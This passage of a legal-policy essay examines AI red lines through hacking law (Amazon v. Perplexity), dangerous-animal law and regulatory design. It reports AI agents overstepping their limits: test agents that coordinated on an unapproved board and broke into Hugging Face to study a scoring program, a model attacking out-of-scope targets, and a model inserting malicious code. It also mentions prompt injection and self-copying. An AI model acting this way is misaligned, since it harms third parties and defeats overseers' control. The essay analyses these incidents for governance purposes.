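Access is unauthorized if the person isn't entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and has no consent from anybody who is. English judges have disagreed about how to apply this. In 1997 the Divisional Court held that two police officers who had cars looked up for private reasons, much as Van Buren did, hadn't committed the offense. Two years later, in an extradition case, the House of Lords held that an American Express analyst's access was unauthorized when she opened customer accounts that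 weren't assigned to her, even though her computer let her open any account.

Under *Van Buren*, the analyst would have a good defense, because the analyst had access to every part of the system involved. The British approach gives more weight to what an employer has told the employee. An AI agent instructed to open one patient's file would therefore exceed its permission by opening another, even if the system allowed it. But the British offense also requires knowledge that the access is unauthorized, which is hard to establish for a model.

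### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it didn't authorize this. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a label called a user-agent string, and Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute.

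On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues, barring the Assistant from Amazon's password-protected accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures*. The Assistant entered with the customer's permission, but Amazon had expressly refused access. According to the law firm WSGR, she considered the question close.

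Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond to cover its losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Chesney refused because she lacked the information to estimate those losses. The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit suspended it on the day it was due to start, while the court considered the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

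On August 4 three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously threw the injunction out. They reasoned as follows:

1. To access a computer is to enter it.
2. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The Assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site.
3. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers.
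4. The Assistant can't be the one who enters either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."
5. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

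The court praised a brief by the digital rights group EFF for clearly explaining how the Assistant works. EFF welcomed the ruling, which made questions about an AI's intent irrelevant. But the ruling may shift legal risk to customers. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against customers. The opinion preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service.

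### What the Ninth Circuit didn't decide

The court didn't decide whether Amazon's refusal made the access unauthorized, which was the basis of Chesney's ruling. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court also didn't decide whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The court allowed that the result might be different if a developer has more control over its agent, and it didn't consider whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. It judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence gathered so far.

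The location where software runs is a rather fragile basis for identifying an intruder. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers, a customer could give the same instruction and receive the same groceries, but Perplexity might then be the one accessing Amazon. Many agents already work that way. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, gives the example of ChatGPT's agent, which uses its own virtual computer.

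Wu would instead ask whether the agent is acting for the user or for its provider. While the agent carries out the user's task, its provider would share the user's permission to enter. The provider would lose that protection if it used the session for its own ends, such as collecting data for another product. Wu adds that every large platform now has an interest on both sides. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent, for example, shops on other retailers' sites.

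This works well for shopping but less well for an agent that exceeds its instructions. An agent asked to find the best deal might break into a supplier's network to check a price. Its user can't authorize this, since he couldn't lawfully enter the network himself. He didn't ask for the intrusion and the provider gains nothing from it, so it is hard to find anyone who intended it.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms on which agents enter (quoted in MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

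At a November hearing, the trial judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On December 1, the judge cut some of the amended claims but allowed those about iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the Assistant relies more heavily on Perplexity's servers on those devices, the August ruling may protect the company less.

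### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The customers in the Amazon case wanted an agent to enter their accounts, but no reports suggest that anyone wanted OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

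METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This finding may help OpenAI correct its training, but the motive would be a weak defense in court. Someone who breaks into an examiner's office to learn how she marks papers is still a burglar if he steals her notes, and the CFAA doesn't require a plan to sell or damage anything.

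Intent is the more serious legal obstacle, and Mishcon de Reya saw it as the gap in the British Act. Wu makes the related point that, under the American statute, a court has to find the intent in a person because present AI systems don't have intentions as humans do.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about access protects OpenAI less than it protected Perplexity, because no customer sent these agents to Hugging Face. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that OpenAI, which counts as a "whoever," accessed Hugging Face through its tools. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff presumably wanted their agents to attack only the test targets. The British offense doesn't require intent to enter a particular computer, which would help a prosecutor a little. The prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at OpenAI knew the access was unauthorized when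 it happened.

The CFAA has a more serious offense for people who recklessly cause damage, but it too applies only if they intentionally accessed the computer without authorization.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, which according to Axios had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The commission can act against unfair business practices without proving that anyone intended to break into a computer. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, and Ropes & Gray sees growing interest in new federal and state laws for AI agents.

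### Whose permission counts

A red line worded only as "no breaking into computer systems" would leave all these disputes unresolved. Drafters also can't use the Ninth Circuit's definition of access, because under it a tool never accesses anything. The British phrase "causes a computer to perform any function" is a better starting point, since an agent can do that wherever its software runs.

The company that operates a system, a customer with an account, and an employee with a password might each claim the right to let an AI agent in. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of David Nosal, a former executive of a recruitment firm, whose associates had used a current employee's login after the firm canceled their own. The court held that the employee couldn't give them permission that the firm had withdrawn. A dissenting judge feared that the ruling would make criminals of people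 who share passwords with their families.

It seems best for a red line to exclude most disputes like Amazon's. The World Economic Forum's council wanted violations to be obviously unacceptable, and few people would see an agent buying soap with its owner's password that way. Contract law can handle such disputes. Under this red line, an agent may enter a system if either the operator or someone with their own valid access has allowed it.

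Amazon's argument about rogue agents is much stronger when applied to a hospital. A hospital may trust a nurse with its records but not an agent that can change a thousand of them in a minute. For hospitals, power grids and similar systems, the red line should require the operator's own permission, regardless of what an employee has agreed to.

### How an agent learns that it has no permission

| Signal | Can the agent see it? | Effect under American hacking law |
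|---|---|---|
| A login page | Yes | Getting past it without valid credentials is unauthorized |
| Terms of service | Only if it looks for them | In the Ninth Circuit, breaking them isn't enough by itself |
| A letter to the developer | Not unless the developer passes it on | Under *Power Ventures*, it can end permission |
| A notice addressed to AI agents | Yes | Unsettled |

Amazon used the last of these against Muse, Meta's shopping agent, in September 2026. Constantin reports that users saw a popup stating that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's conditions. Such a notice is useful evidence because the agent's log would show that it appeared, whereas a letter in a legal department's files proves what the developer knew but very little about the model.

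The absence of a barrier is harder to interpret. It means that anyone may enter a public web page, but on a hospital's internal network it may only mean that somebody forgot to set a password. A person who found patient records there would know that he wasn't meant to see them. A red line should therefore cover systems that are plainly private, even if nothing stops the agent from entering.

### What the agent must have been able to tell

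The British standard of actual knowledge would excuse a model for its own bad reasoning. Mythos 5 kept finding poor arguments that its real target was simulated, and that standard might treat each resulting conclusion as an honest belief. A standard that ignored what the agent could tell would be too strict. If testers tell a model that a network is a simulation, and everything it sees is consistent with that, its attack shows that the testers were careless and is weak evidence of how the model treats real victims.

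An objective test avoids both problems because it depends on whether a careful person with the same information would have realized that permission was missing. It is too strict a basis for sending anyone to prison, but a finding that a model crossed the line need not lead to prison for anyone. The line could then read: an AI agent must not enter a private computer system when neither the operator nor anyone with valid access has allowed it to, and the information available to the agent makes this clear.

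| Case | Has the agent crossed the line? |
|---|---|
| It collects public profiles against a website's terms | No, because the pages aren't private |
| It shops through a customer's account after the store objects | No, because the customer has valid access |
| It attacks a real company that it has been told is simulated | Only if the evidence clearly showed that the company was real |
| It breaks into Hugging Face to study a scoring program | Yes, unless it had good reason to think that Hugging Face was part of the test |

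Developers can make the third case rarer by stating the permitted targets and telling agents to stop and ask when they are unsure. A single sentence limiting the scope greatly reduced GPT-6 Astra's misconduct in the simulated tests described earlier.

The drafter also has to decide how to count violations. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one violation or as about 700, one for each agent that joined. Some other agents may have helped by passing on messages without entering any system themselves. The share of agents that joined is probably the most useful figure for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but so many of them were in contact that a tester can infer little from one agent's decision about what another would have done alone.

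## Dangerous animals: when the thing possessed can act

As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI chose the steps its agents took inside Hugging Face. Weapons law offers little guidance here because a pistol does nothing until somebody handles it, whereas a dog can escape and bite a child while its owner is asleep. English law regulates animals by their kind, by the individual animal's known tendencies, and by what the animal does.

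In each case the duty falls on a person. The *Animals Act 1971* calls this person the keeper, defined as the owner or anyone who possesses the animal. Smith notes in *Liability under the Animals Act 1971* that the head of the household also counts as a keeper if the owner is under 16. Someone whose animal escapes remains its keeper until another person becomes its keeper. The same rule would be useful for an AI agent that had copied itself onto a stranger's server.

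### Elephants, horses and the one-bite rule

Under section 2(1) of the Act, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species must pay for the damage it causes, even if he took every precaution. According to the definition quoted in Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them*, a species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are normally likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. A gentle species can therefore qualify because of its size.

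The older common law was much the same. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which chased the dog and knocked over a booth, injuring a woman. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but made the circus pay because elephants as a species are dangerous.

For other animals, section 2(2) requires the victim to prove three things:

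1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
2. That likelihood came from a characteristic that animals of the species don't normally have, or have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew about the characteristic.

Courts have had the most trouble with the second condition. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something terrified a group of horses, and they broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The House of Lords held the keepers liable by three to two, because bolting is normal for horses only in particular circumstances, such as when they are frightened. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), the Court of Appeal added that a keeper who knows how horses in general behave in such circumstances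 meets the knowledge requirement, even if his own horse has never behaved that way.

One judge called this provision "oracular and opaque" and another called its drafting "grotesque", according to Deka Chambers' *Briefing PI July 2021* (2021). Anyone drafting an AI rule about known tendencies should expect similar trouble separating a model's normal behavior from its unusual behavior.

The traditional American rule makes a dog's owner strictly liable if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous. It is called the one-bite rule, although a dog that lunges at visitors can put its owner on notice before it bites anyone. California and many other states have replaced it with statutes that make owners liable for the first bite too. In *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), New York's highest court let a postal worker bitten by a dog sue in negligence as well as in strict liability,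 which it had not allowed since 2006.

### Banned types and dogs out of control

Section 1 of the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* makes it a crime to keep certain types of dog without a certificate of exemption. The types are the pit bull terrier, Japanese tosa, Dogo Argentino, Fila Brasileiro and, since February 2024, the XL Bully. An owner with a certificate must keep the dog muzzled and on a lead in public, so the ban includes a duty to keep the dog safely. As of July 1, 2026, owners no longer need third-party insurance, according to the veterinary charity PDSA (2026), so a badly injured victim may now find that the owner can't pay.

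Section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 covers dogs of any breed. It makes the owner, or whoever is in charge of the dog, guilty if the dog is dangerously out of control (Hodder Education, *The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*). A dog meets that test if there are grounds for reasonable fear that it will injure somebody, even if it doesn't bite anyone.

Webb (2026), in *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny*, reports that Ashley Warren received ten years in prison for owning one of two dogs that killed his mother-in-law. Keeping a banned dog carries at most six months, so a sentence of that length depends on section 3, which allows up to fourteen years for a death.

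The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the owner was careless, but does have to show that something the owner did or failed to do contributed to the dog being out of control in a public place. The Court of Appeal overturned a conviction for this reason in *R v Robinson-Pierre* (2013), where police broke down a man's door to search his home, and his pit bull attacked them and followed them into the street.

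| Rule | What it depends on | AI counterpart | What the keeper faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous species | What animals of this kind can do | Capability line | Paying for the damage |
| Banned type | Appearance, as a stand-in for power and temperament | Capability line based on a proxy, such as training compute | Prosecution for keeping the dog without a certificate |
| Known characteristic | What this animal is likely to do | Propensity line | Paying for damage that results from the characteristic |
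| Dangerously out of control | What the dog does or seems about to do | Behavioral line | Prosecution, with a longer sentence if it hurts someone |

A propensity line is a behavioral line about what a model tends to do. Courts refuse to punish people for their tendencies, but magistrates can order an owner to control a dangerous dog, or have it destroyed, without convicting anyone. An order to retrain a model would be similar.

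### Do breed bans reduce injuries?

Wyker and Gupta (2024), in *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, compared 48 zip codes where towns banned or restricted certain breeds with 94 where they didn't. From 2010 to 2015, the areas with breed laws averaged 104 emergency visits for dog bites a year per 100,000 residents, and the others averaged 99. They then matched the areas on their shares of rented homes, households with dogs, and young boys, whom dogs bite most often. After matching, the rate was 1.08 times as high in the areas with breed laws. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.97 to 1.20, so a large reduction in visits is unlikely.

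Both researchers work for the ASPCA, an animal charity that opposes breed laws. A more serious weakness is that towns with the worst dog problems may have been the most likely to pass such laws, which would hide some of the benefit. The study also counted every bite that led to an emergency visit, so preventing a few fatal maulings would hardly change the total.

Denmark banned thirteen dog breeds in 2010. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,622 bites treated in Odense between 2002 and 2015. The study had data from before the ban but no comparison city. Average bites per half-year fell by 15% after the ban, but the change was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for earlier trends.

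Owners of eleven of those breeds could keep their dogs if they muzzled them in public, so bites in public places should have fallen at once. These bites were 22% above the projection, but the uncertainty ranged from 36% below to 105% above, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect. About seven in ten bites happened in private places, where the muzzle rule didn't apply.

Some studies do support bans. Raghavan and colleagues reported in 2013 that hospital admissions for dog bites in Manitoba fell where local governments banned pit bulls. Admissions are a better measure of serious injury than emergency visits, but they are rarer, so chance affects them more.

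Banning a few types of dog probably does little to reduce the total number of bites, because popular breeds cause most of them. The evidence that bans do or don't reduce deaths is much weaker. A ban on the most capable AI models would be just as hard to evaluate, because it wouldn't reduce everyday AI fraud, and the disasters it was meant to prevent would hopefully be too rare to show whether the ban worked.

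### The XL Bully ban

The government announced the XL Bully ban in September 2023 after a series of deaths. It expected about 10,000 dogs, but owners registered more than 50,000, according to the Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act*. The committee, which advises the government on animal welfare, concluded that ministers lacked adequate data for the decision. By January 2025 police had seized more than 4,500 dogs, and they expected to spend up to £25 million on kennels and vets that financial year.

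The published figures don't justify police chiefs' certainty, in the NPCC's *500% increase in police costs for dealing with dangerous dogs*, that the ban had "undoubtedly" driven down attacks. Countryfile's *Two years on* gives 32,568 recorded dog offenses in 2024, up 4% from 2023. Elliott's *Britain's dog attack crisis* reports that a separate count, of attacks causing injury, rose from 16,040 in 2020 to 29,400 in 2025.

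These figures don't show that the ban failed either. The BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* reports that official statistics don't separate attacks by type of dog. XL Bullies could be biting fewer people while other dogs bite more. A witness told a House of Commons committee that bites by banned types had fallen while attacks overall rose.

Recorded deaths from dog attacks fell from 15 in 2023 to 8 by mid-November 2024. But Vet Times' *XL bully ban repeats past failures says leading vet* quotes a vet's warning that the count uses inquest dates, so some of those people had died earlier.

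The ban also works slowly, because tens of thousands of registered dogs are still alive and don't have to wear muzzles at home. Owners may no longer breed them, so most of any benefit should come over the next decade.

### Judging by appearance

The XL Bully is a legal type, not a recognized breed. According to Kinship's *XL Bully Dog Exemption*, to count as one, an adult male must stand at least 20 inches at the shoulder and an adult female 19, and the dog must have enough other features, such as a blocky head and a broad chest. An expert interviewed by Countryfile says a dog needs about two-thirds of the listed features, and that the definition has caught some pedigree dogs of other breeds, including cane corsos. An owner who disputes the classification in court must prove that the dog is not an XL Bully.

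The definition also misses some powerful dogs. Breeders now sell "pocket bullies", which are too short to fall under the ban but reportedly just as strong, according to Vet Times' *Rise in pocket bully dogs ‘inevitable’, experts warn* (2026).

Training compute has much the same role in AI law as height does here, and developers can likewise stay just below the threshold. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers and gives it some of the large model's ability with much less computation. The EU's AI Act partly deals with this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold based on other listed features, such as the number of users. This catches more of the dangerous models but makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether the rules will apply.

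Height is a poor guide to a dog's temperament, and training compute is a poor guide to a model's. Morrill and colleagues found in 2022 that breed explained only about 9% of the variation in dogs' behavior. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, published in 2026, proposes assessing the bite risk of individual dogs instead. The equivalent for AI is testing a model's propensities. Mythos 5 and its successors behaved very differently in the same simulated attacks, and nobody could have predicted that from their training compute.

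### Should the law treat AI agents like animals?

Scholars compared robots to animals long before today's AI agents existed. Kelley and colleagues proposed in 2010 that liability law treat robots like domesticated animals. In 2013 Duffy and Hopkins argued that owners of self-driving cars should be strictly liable, as many dog owners are. Animals and machines can both do harm that their owners didn't choose, and neither can pay for it. Johnson and Verdicchio replied in 2018 that the analogy is misleading on legal liability and other matters.

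*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting the Animals Act to AI agents, with the user as keeper. It argues that if an agent had never behaved dangerously before, its user wouldn't know of the danger and so wouldn't be liable. But this objection applies only to section 2(2), because a lion's keeper is liable whatever he knew. Even under section 2(2), if operators generally know that agents tend to get around obstacles by breaking rules, *Welsh* suggests that an operator could be liable the first time his own agent does so.

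An intrusion by one copy of an AI model is evidence about every copy, whereas a dog's bite is evidence only about that dog. Suppose 200 companies run the same agent and none is liable for its own first incident. Up to 200 victims would then bear their own losses. If the first incident at any company counted as notice to all of them, only one victim would. This rule would need a public register so that companies could learn of incidents elsewhere. It would also have to allow for differences in setup, because an agent with passwords and vague instructions may behave much worse than a copy without them.

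A person who sets a dog on someone can be liable for battery, and the same reasoning applies to a user who orders an AI agent to attack. But an AI agent can follow a page of written limits, which makes it more like an employee than a dog. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, a more helpful guide to when liability should arise, but doubts that requiring harm to be foreseeable suits agents that behave so unpredictably.

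Strangers can also instruct an agent, for example by hiding text in a web page it reads. The circus in *Behrens* had to pay even though somebody else's dog started the trouble. A similar rule for agents would give operators a strong reason to protect them from hidden instructions.

The maker's role seems to be the strongest argument against copying the Animals Act unchanged. A breeder has some influence on a puppy's temperament, but the owner usually has more. With AI, the developer trains the tendency into the model and can often correct every hosted copy at once, while the user can do little beyond giving careful instructions. Treating the user as the only keeper would put the cost on the person least able to prevent the harm.

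Under the Act's definition, the keeper of a model that runs on its developer's servers would be the developer, since customers don't possess the model. Someone who downloads a model fits the definition better than the developer does, but the developer still shaped the model's tendencies before publishing it. Product liability law already lets victims sue manufacturers of defective goods, and there is no good reason to treat AI developers as leniently as breeders.

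A dog's first bite may come without warning, which is the best reason for excusing the owner. A developer can run thousands of trials before anyone else uses the model, so it has a much weaker case for being excused for the first incident. A rule based on known tendencies would still be tolerable for an agent that orders the wrong groceries, but for a model that could help start an epidemic, it is better to use the rule for lions, which makes the keeper liable even for the first attack.

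Stricter rules for dangerous kinds of AI could also change who builds them. *Governing AI Agents* warns that holding specialized agents to a higher standard might lead OpenAI and Google to avoid making them, so that poorer companies with less safe products make them instead. A legislature could reduce that risk by applying the rule for lions to any model with the dangerous ability, whether its developer sells it as a specialist tool or a general assistant.

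## Developers' holdings or models' conduct: whom an AI red line binds

Legislatures write the rules on dangerous dogs for their keepers, because a dog can't break the law. AI red lines often don't specify which people they bind. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five red lines in Beijing. The first, in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without a person's express approval and help. But a court can't fine or imprison a model. As *Law-Following AI* points out, modern law always directs its commands at people, even when it regulates a company or protects an animal.

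### Three translations of one red line

Anyone who turns the line on self-copying into law has to name a person or company and decide what that party must do. There are three main options:

- A ban on holding: no company may have a model that is able to copy itself to another computer without permission.
- A design duty: a company must build and run its models so that they don't do this.
- Liability: a company must pay, or face punishment, when one of its models does it.

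| Translation | What someone must prove | When the rule applies | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on holding | That the model has the ability and, if the penalty is prison, that the company knew | As soon as training ends | A regulator or prosecutor, who has to bring the ability out |
| Design duty | That the company took the required precautions, or that it didn't | Before release and while the model runs | The company, if it needs approval first; otherwise the regulator |
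| Liability | That the model copied itself, whose model it was and, in a claim for damages, what harm followed | After the event | The victim or a prosecutor |

Suppose a model copies itself in nine out of ten tests when testers give it access to its own weights, a rented server and an instruction to try. In ordinary work, it tries once in 100,000 sessions, so if customers run a million sessions a year, the developer should expect about ten attempts. Under a ban on possessing models that can copy themselves, the developer is in violation the day training ends, even if the model stays on a sealed machine. Under a design duty, the developer complies if it keeps the weights where the model can't reach them. Under a liability rule, the developer faces no penalty until a copy gets out, and a copy hidden on a stranger's server may be hard to find or trace.

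For this red line, the ban on holding seems the worst of the three. A model is a set of files, and copying files takes little skill. Finding enough chips to run the copy is harder, but a capable programming agent could probably copy its own weights if somebody gave it access to them. A ban on holding any model with that ability would therefore cover many useful agents, even those whose developers keep the weights well out of the agent's reach.

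Access is also easier to inspect than ability. In December 2025, 76 experts discussed red lines at a closed session in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports one proposal to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them, and to bar them from large financial and cloud computing services. The participants recognized that a capable model might get around these limits by finding a back door or persuading a person to provide what it needs.

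### Who has to show that a model is safe

Three of the five Beijing red lines concern what a system can do: copy or improve itself, carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other lines. A fourth, on power seeking, concerns a system's actions. The fifth forbids systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and whether a system does so depends on the user as well as the model.

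IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show that their systems won't cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A criminal court could hardly imprison an engineer for failing to prove her innocence, but licensing agencies routinely put the burden of proof on applicants. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it.

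Developers would find it much easier to prove compliance with behavioral lines than with capability lines. A developer can show that, in a million sessions, its model had no access to its weights and never tried to copy itself. To show that the model is *unable* to copy itself, the developer would have to rule out every way of eliciting the ability. No number of failed tests can do that, and a mathematical proof about everything a large language model might do seems far off.

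The red line on deception matters so much because a developer's evidence about the other four lines is worth very little if a system can consistently fool its testers.

### What the EU and California require

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act mostly forbids practices, such as using AI to infer people's political opinions from biometric data. It binds the companies and public bodies that sell or use AI systems, so applying it doesn't require deciding what duties a system owes. But according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban on manipulative techniques to systems that manipulate people even when no human intended it. In those cases the ban comes close to liability for a model's conduct.

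Article 55, by contrast, is a design duty. Besides testing their models, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay," and the office can fine them if they don't. The article doesn't list forbidden capabilities or set a score above which a developer may not release a model. A code of practice adds detail, including a commitment not to proceed in some circumstances, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it binds only the companies that sign it.

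Under one draft of that code, developers were asked to consider a propensity called "lawlessness," defined as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. This definition describes a model's conduct without claiming that the model has duties of its own.

California's SB 53 uses the same device. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The harm must amount to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't forbid companies to hold such a model. It imposes a design duty whose content developers largely choose, because they write the safety frameworks they must follow.

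A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would instead have made developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime when done by "an adult human of sound mind." A victim wouldn't have had to prove that the developer had been careless. The bill is simple, but like any liability rule, it deters less when the developer couldn't pay for the harm.

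Schwab and colleagues, citing Gomez and colleagues, note that neither the California law nor the EU's Act requires developers to report near misses. This is a serious gap in a rule about models' conduct, because a regulator who learns only of successful attacks would miss some of the best evidence about what a model tends to do. Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, for instance, did no harm that AISI could find.

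### Developers' thresholds as safe-keeping duties

OpenAI and Anthropic have set capability thresholds for themselves. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Neither level requires the company to delete the model, so in legal terms both levels impose safe-keeping duties.

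In early August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On September 1 it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, starting with a limited set of organizations. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

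If OpenAI's threshold had been a ban on possession, the company would have had to destroy the model or remove the dangerous ability. Instead, it kept the model and restricted who could use that ability, much as a registered laboratory keeps anthrax but lets only vetted staff handle it.

Anthropic's thresholds have worked like a duty to keep something safe. In May 2025 the company tightened the security around Claude Opus 4's weights and restricted the model's help with biological and chemical weapons, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. That evidence wouldn't be enough to convict anyone of possession, but a safe-keeping duty can apply on suspicion because locking something up is much less of a burden than giving it up.

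However, government inspectors oversee laboratories that hold anthrax, whereas each of these companies wrote its own threshold, ran the tests and decided who got access. The companies can also change their conditions. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Participants at the London session wanted regulators to measure how well companies keep to their own frameworks. The Future Society presents this as an opportunity because the companies have already set the limits. It would be a useful start, but it would reward companies that promise little.

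Thresholds like OpenAI's also protect better against thieves and malicious customers than against the model itself. In AISI's simulated tests, Astra sometimes attacked outsiders even when it had been clearly told they were out of scope. Limiting who may use its hacking skills doesn't control how it will behave for an honest customer, so its propensity needs a separate test.

### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

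Schwab and colleagues looked for prohibitions in nineteen countries and the European Union, all places that don't host a developer at the frontier. They considered dividing the rules into uses and behaviors, as the World Economic Forum's council does, but almost every rule would then have fallen into the same group, because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate what people and companies do. They used three classes instead:

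| Class | What it targets | Number found | How a state would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A particular application or setting, whatever else the system can do | 90 | Policing conduct |
| Capability | What a system can do, however people use it | 24 | Testing before release |
| Outcome | A specified harmful result, whatever anyone intended | 13 | Incident reports and liability |

There are nearly four times as many prohibitions on use as on capability. The prohibitions on use are also stronger, since about half are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the 24 on capability. Ten of those 24 come from the United Arab Emirates, which relies mostly on guidance that uses the word "should."

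None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a set capability threshold. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. OpenAI's framework has a more detailed working threshold for hacking capability than any of these rules, which a government could copy.

A single fear, such as loss of control, can also produce duties for different people. Ethics guidance in the Emirates says AI shouldn't autonomously hurt or deceive humans, but gives no one in particular a precise duty. New South Wales asks government agencies about limits on self-replication and a switch that stops the system in real time. India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions, which puts the burden on whoever runs the system, and the EU's code calls on the developer not to proceed.

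Enforcement is weak in all three classes. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% don't specify how to detect a breach. Only 14% of the rest, about eight rules, identify a monitor other than the regulated party. The omission is most common among absolute prohibitions, the strictest bans, where 27 of 39 specify no means of detection. Many of them are in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary police work.

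Developers also do much of their own checking. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, 90 allow self-assessment and only six are binding. Two of those six, in the EU and South Korea, apply to the company that built the model, although the study's abstract counts only the EU. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. A ban on holding a dangerous model would have little effect in the other ten jurisdictions until someone could order developers to submit to testing.

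Schwab and colleagues conclude that regulators can enforce many rules about use only after harm occurs. This slightly overstates the problem, because a regulator can stop a company from scraping photographs of faces before the resulting database harms anyone. But the regulator has to wait until the company starts scraping, whereas it can test an AI model for a capability before the model is released.

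These counts measure how many rules governments have written, not how strict or effective the rules are. The study also leaves out the United States, China, military uses and voluntary company commitments, so it misses the places where most frontier models are built and the documents in which most capability thresholds appear. It is good evidence that legislatures find it easier to write rules about conduct, but it doesn't show that they considered and rejected red lines based on capability.

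### Giving duties to the agent itself

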